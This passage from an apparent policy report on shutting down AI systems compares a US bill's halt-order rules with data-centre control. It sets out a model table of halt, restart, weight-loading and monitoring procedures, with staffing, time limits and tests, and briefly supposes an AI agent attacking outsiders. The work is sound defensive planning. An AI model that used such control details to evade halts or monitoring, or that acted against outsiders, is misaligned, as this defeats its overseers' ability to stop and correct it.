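H.R. 9917 would partly answer Frazier's questions. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate. The bill is less clear about what would justify an order, because its definition of lost control includes a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. A determined official could probably apply that definition to a good deal of ordinary misbehaviour, and the company would have to comply while it appealed.

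The bill also directs orders at companies that sell access to AI, whereas NC12 targets data centres. In the Brown University example, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model on rented racks. The firm would probably earn too little from the model for the American bill to cover it, and the bill would not cover the data centre's owner. Officials could still go to court, but they could not lawfully cut the power themselves quickly, as Colgan and colleagues found.

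A technician may get a call from someone who claims to speak for the government. The order could be forged, and obeying it could wrongly halt a system, but checking it takes time. If an AI agent seems to be attacking outsiders, the technician can first unplug its internet lines, which is easy to undo, and then call back a number from a paper list to check the order.

### A model specification

The specification below is for an imaginary data centre with 1,000 servers in 200 racks, which runs AI agents and a public chatbot. Hospitals use the chatbot but have a tested fallback. Two technicians are on site day and night, and seven key holders work under different managers, some of them outside the company. A site that only runs internal tests could drop the night shift if it used automatic halts instead.

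Some of the limits come from earlier calculations. The 35-minute limit for a halt is the on-site figure in the time budget. The two-week limit for locked firmware allows one pair to do 167 hours of work alongside their other duties. Every remote test in the last column should fail, and staff should treat any that succeeds as a security incident.

| Operation | Who | Where | How many people | Time limit | Test |
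|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a job or rack, or withdraw permissions | Any operator or technician on duty | At a desk or at the rack | 1 | 35 minutes from the alert | Monthly drill, and every rack switch each quarter |
| Halt the whole hall | Any technician or guard | Button outside the hall | 1 | 1 minute from the decision | Button and wiring each quarter, breakers at a yearly planned shutdown |
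| Carry out a government order to halt | Duty manager, after calling back | At a desk, with technicians at the racks | 1 | 35 minutes from the call | Yearly exercise that includes a forged order |
| Reset after an emergency stop | Technicians | At the racks | 2 | None | Remote reset attempt each month |
| Authorise a restart | Key holders, at least one from outside the company | At the HSM | 3 of 7 | Takes effect after 12 hours, or 30 minutes if an outside investigator confirms that the halt was a mistake | Rehearsal twice a year, including an order with too few approvals |
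| Restore approved weights or instructions | Engineer | At a desk | 1 | 15 minutes | Monthly, on one rack |
| Load new weights or instructions, or grant permissions | Engineer and reviewer | At their desks | 2 | None | Monthly attempt with one approval missing |
| Change the rule for which weights or keys the servers accept | Technicians, after key holders sign the change | At the servers and the HSM | 2, plus 3 of 7 | Takes effect after 12 hours | Remote attempt each quarter |
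| Switch off monitoring | Technicians, after security staff agree | At the monitors' own switch | 2 | Monitoring returns after 1 hour | Remote attempt each month, and a check that the alarm reaches staff |
| Replace locked firmware | Technicians, with a signed file | At each server, off the network | 2 | 2 weeks, with vulnerable servers off the network if intruders are using the flaw | Remote attempt on a sample of servers each quarter |
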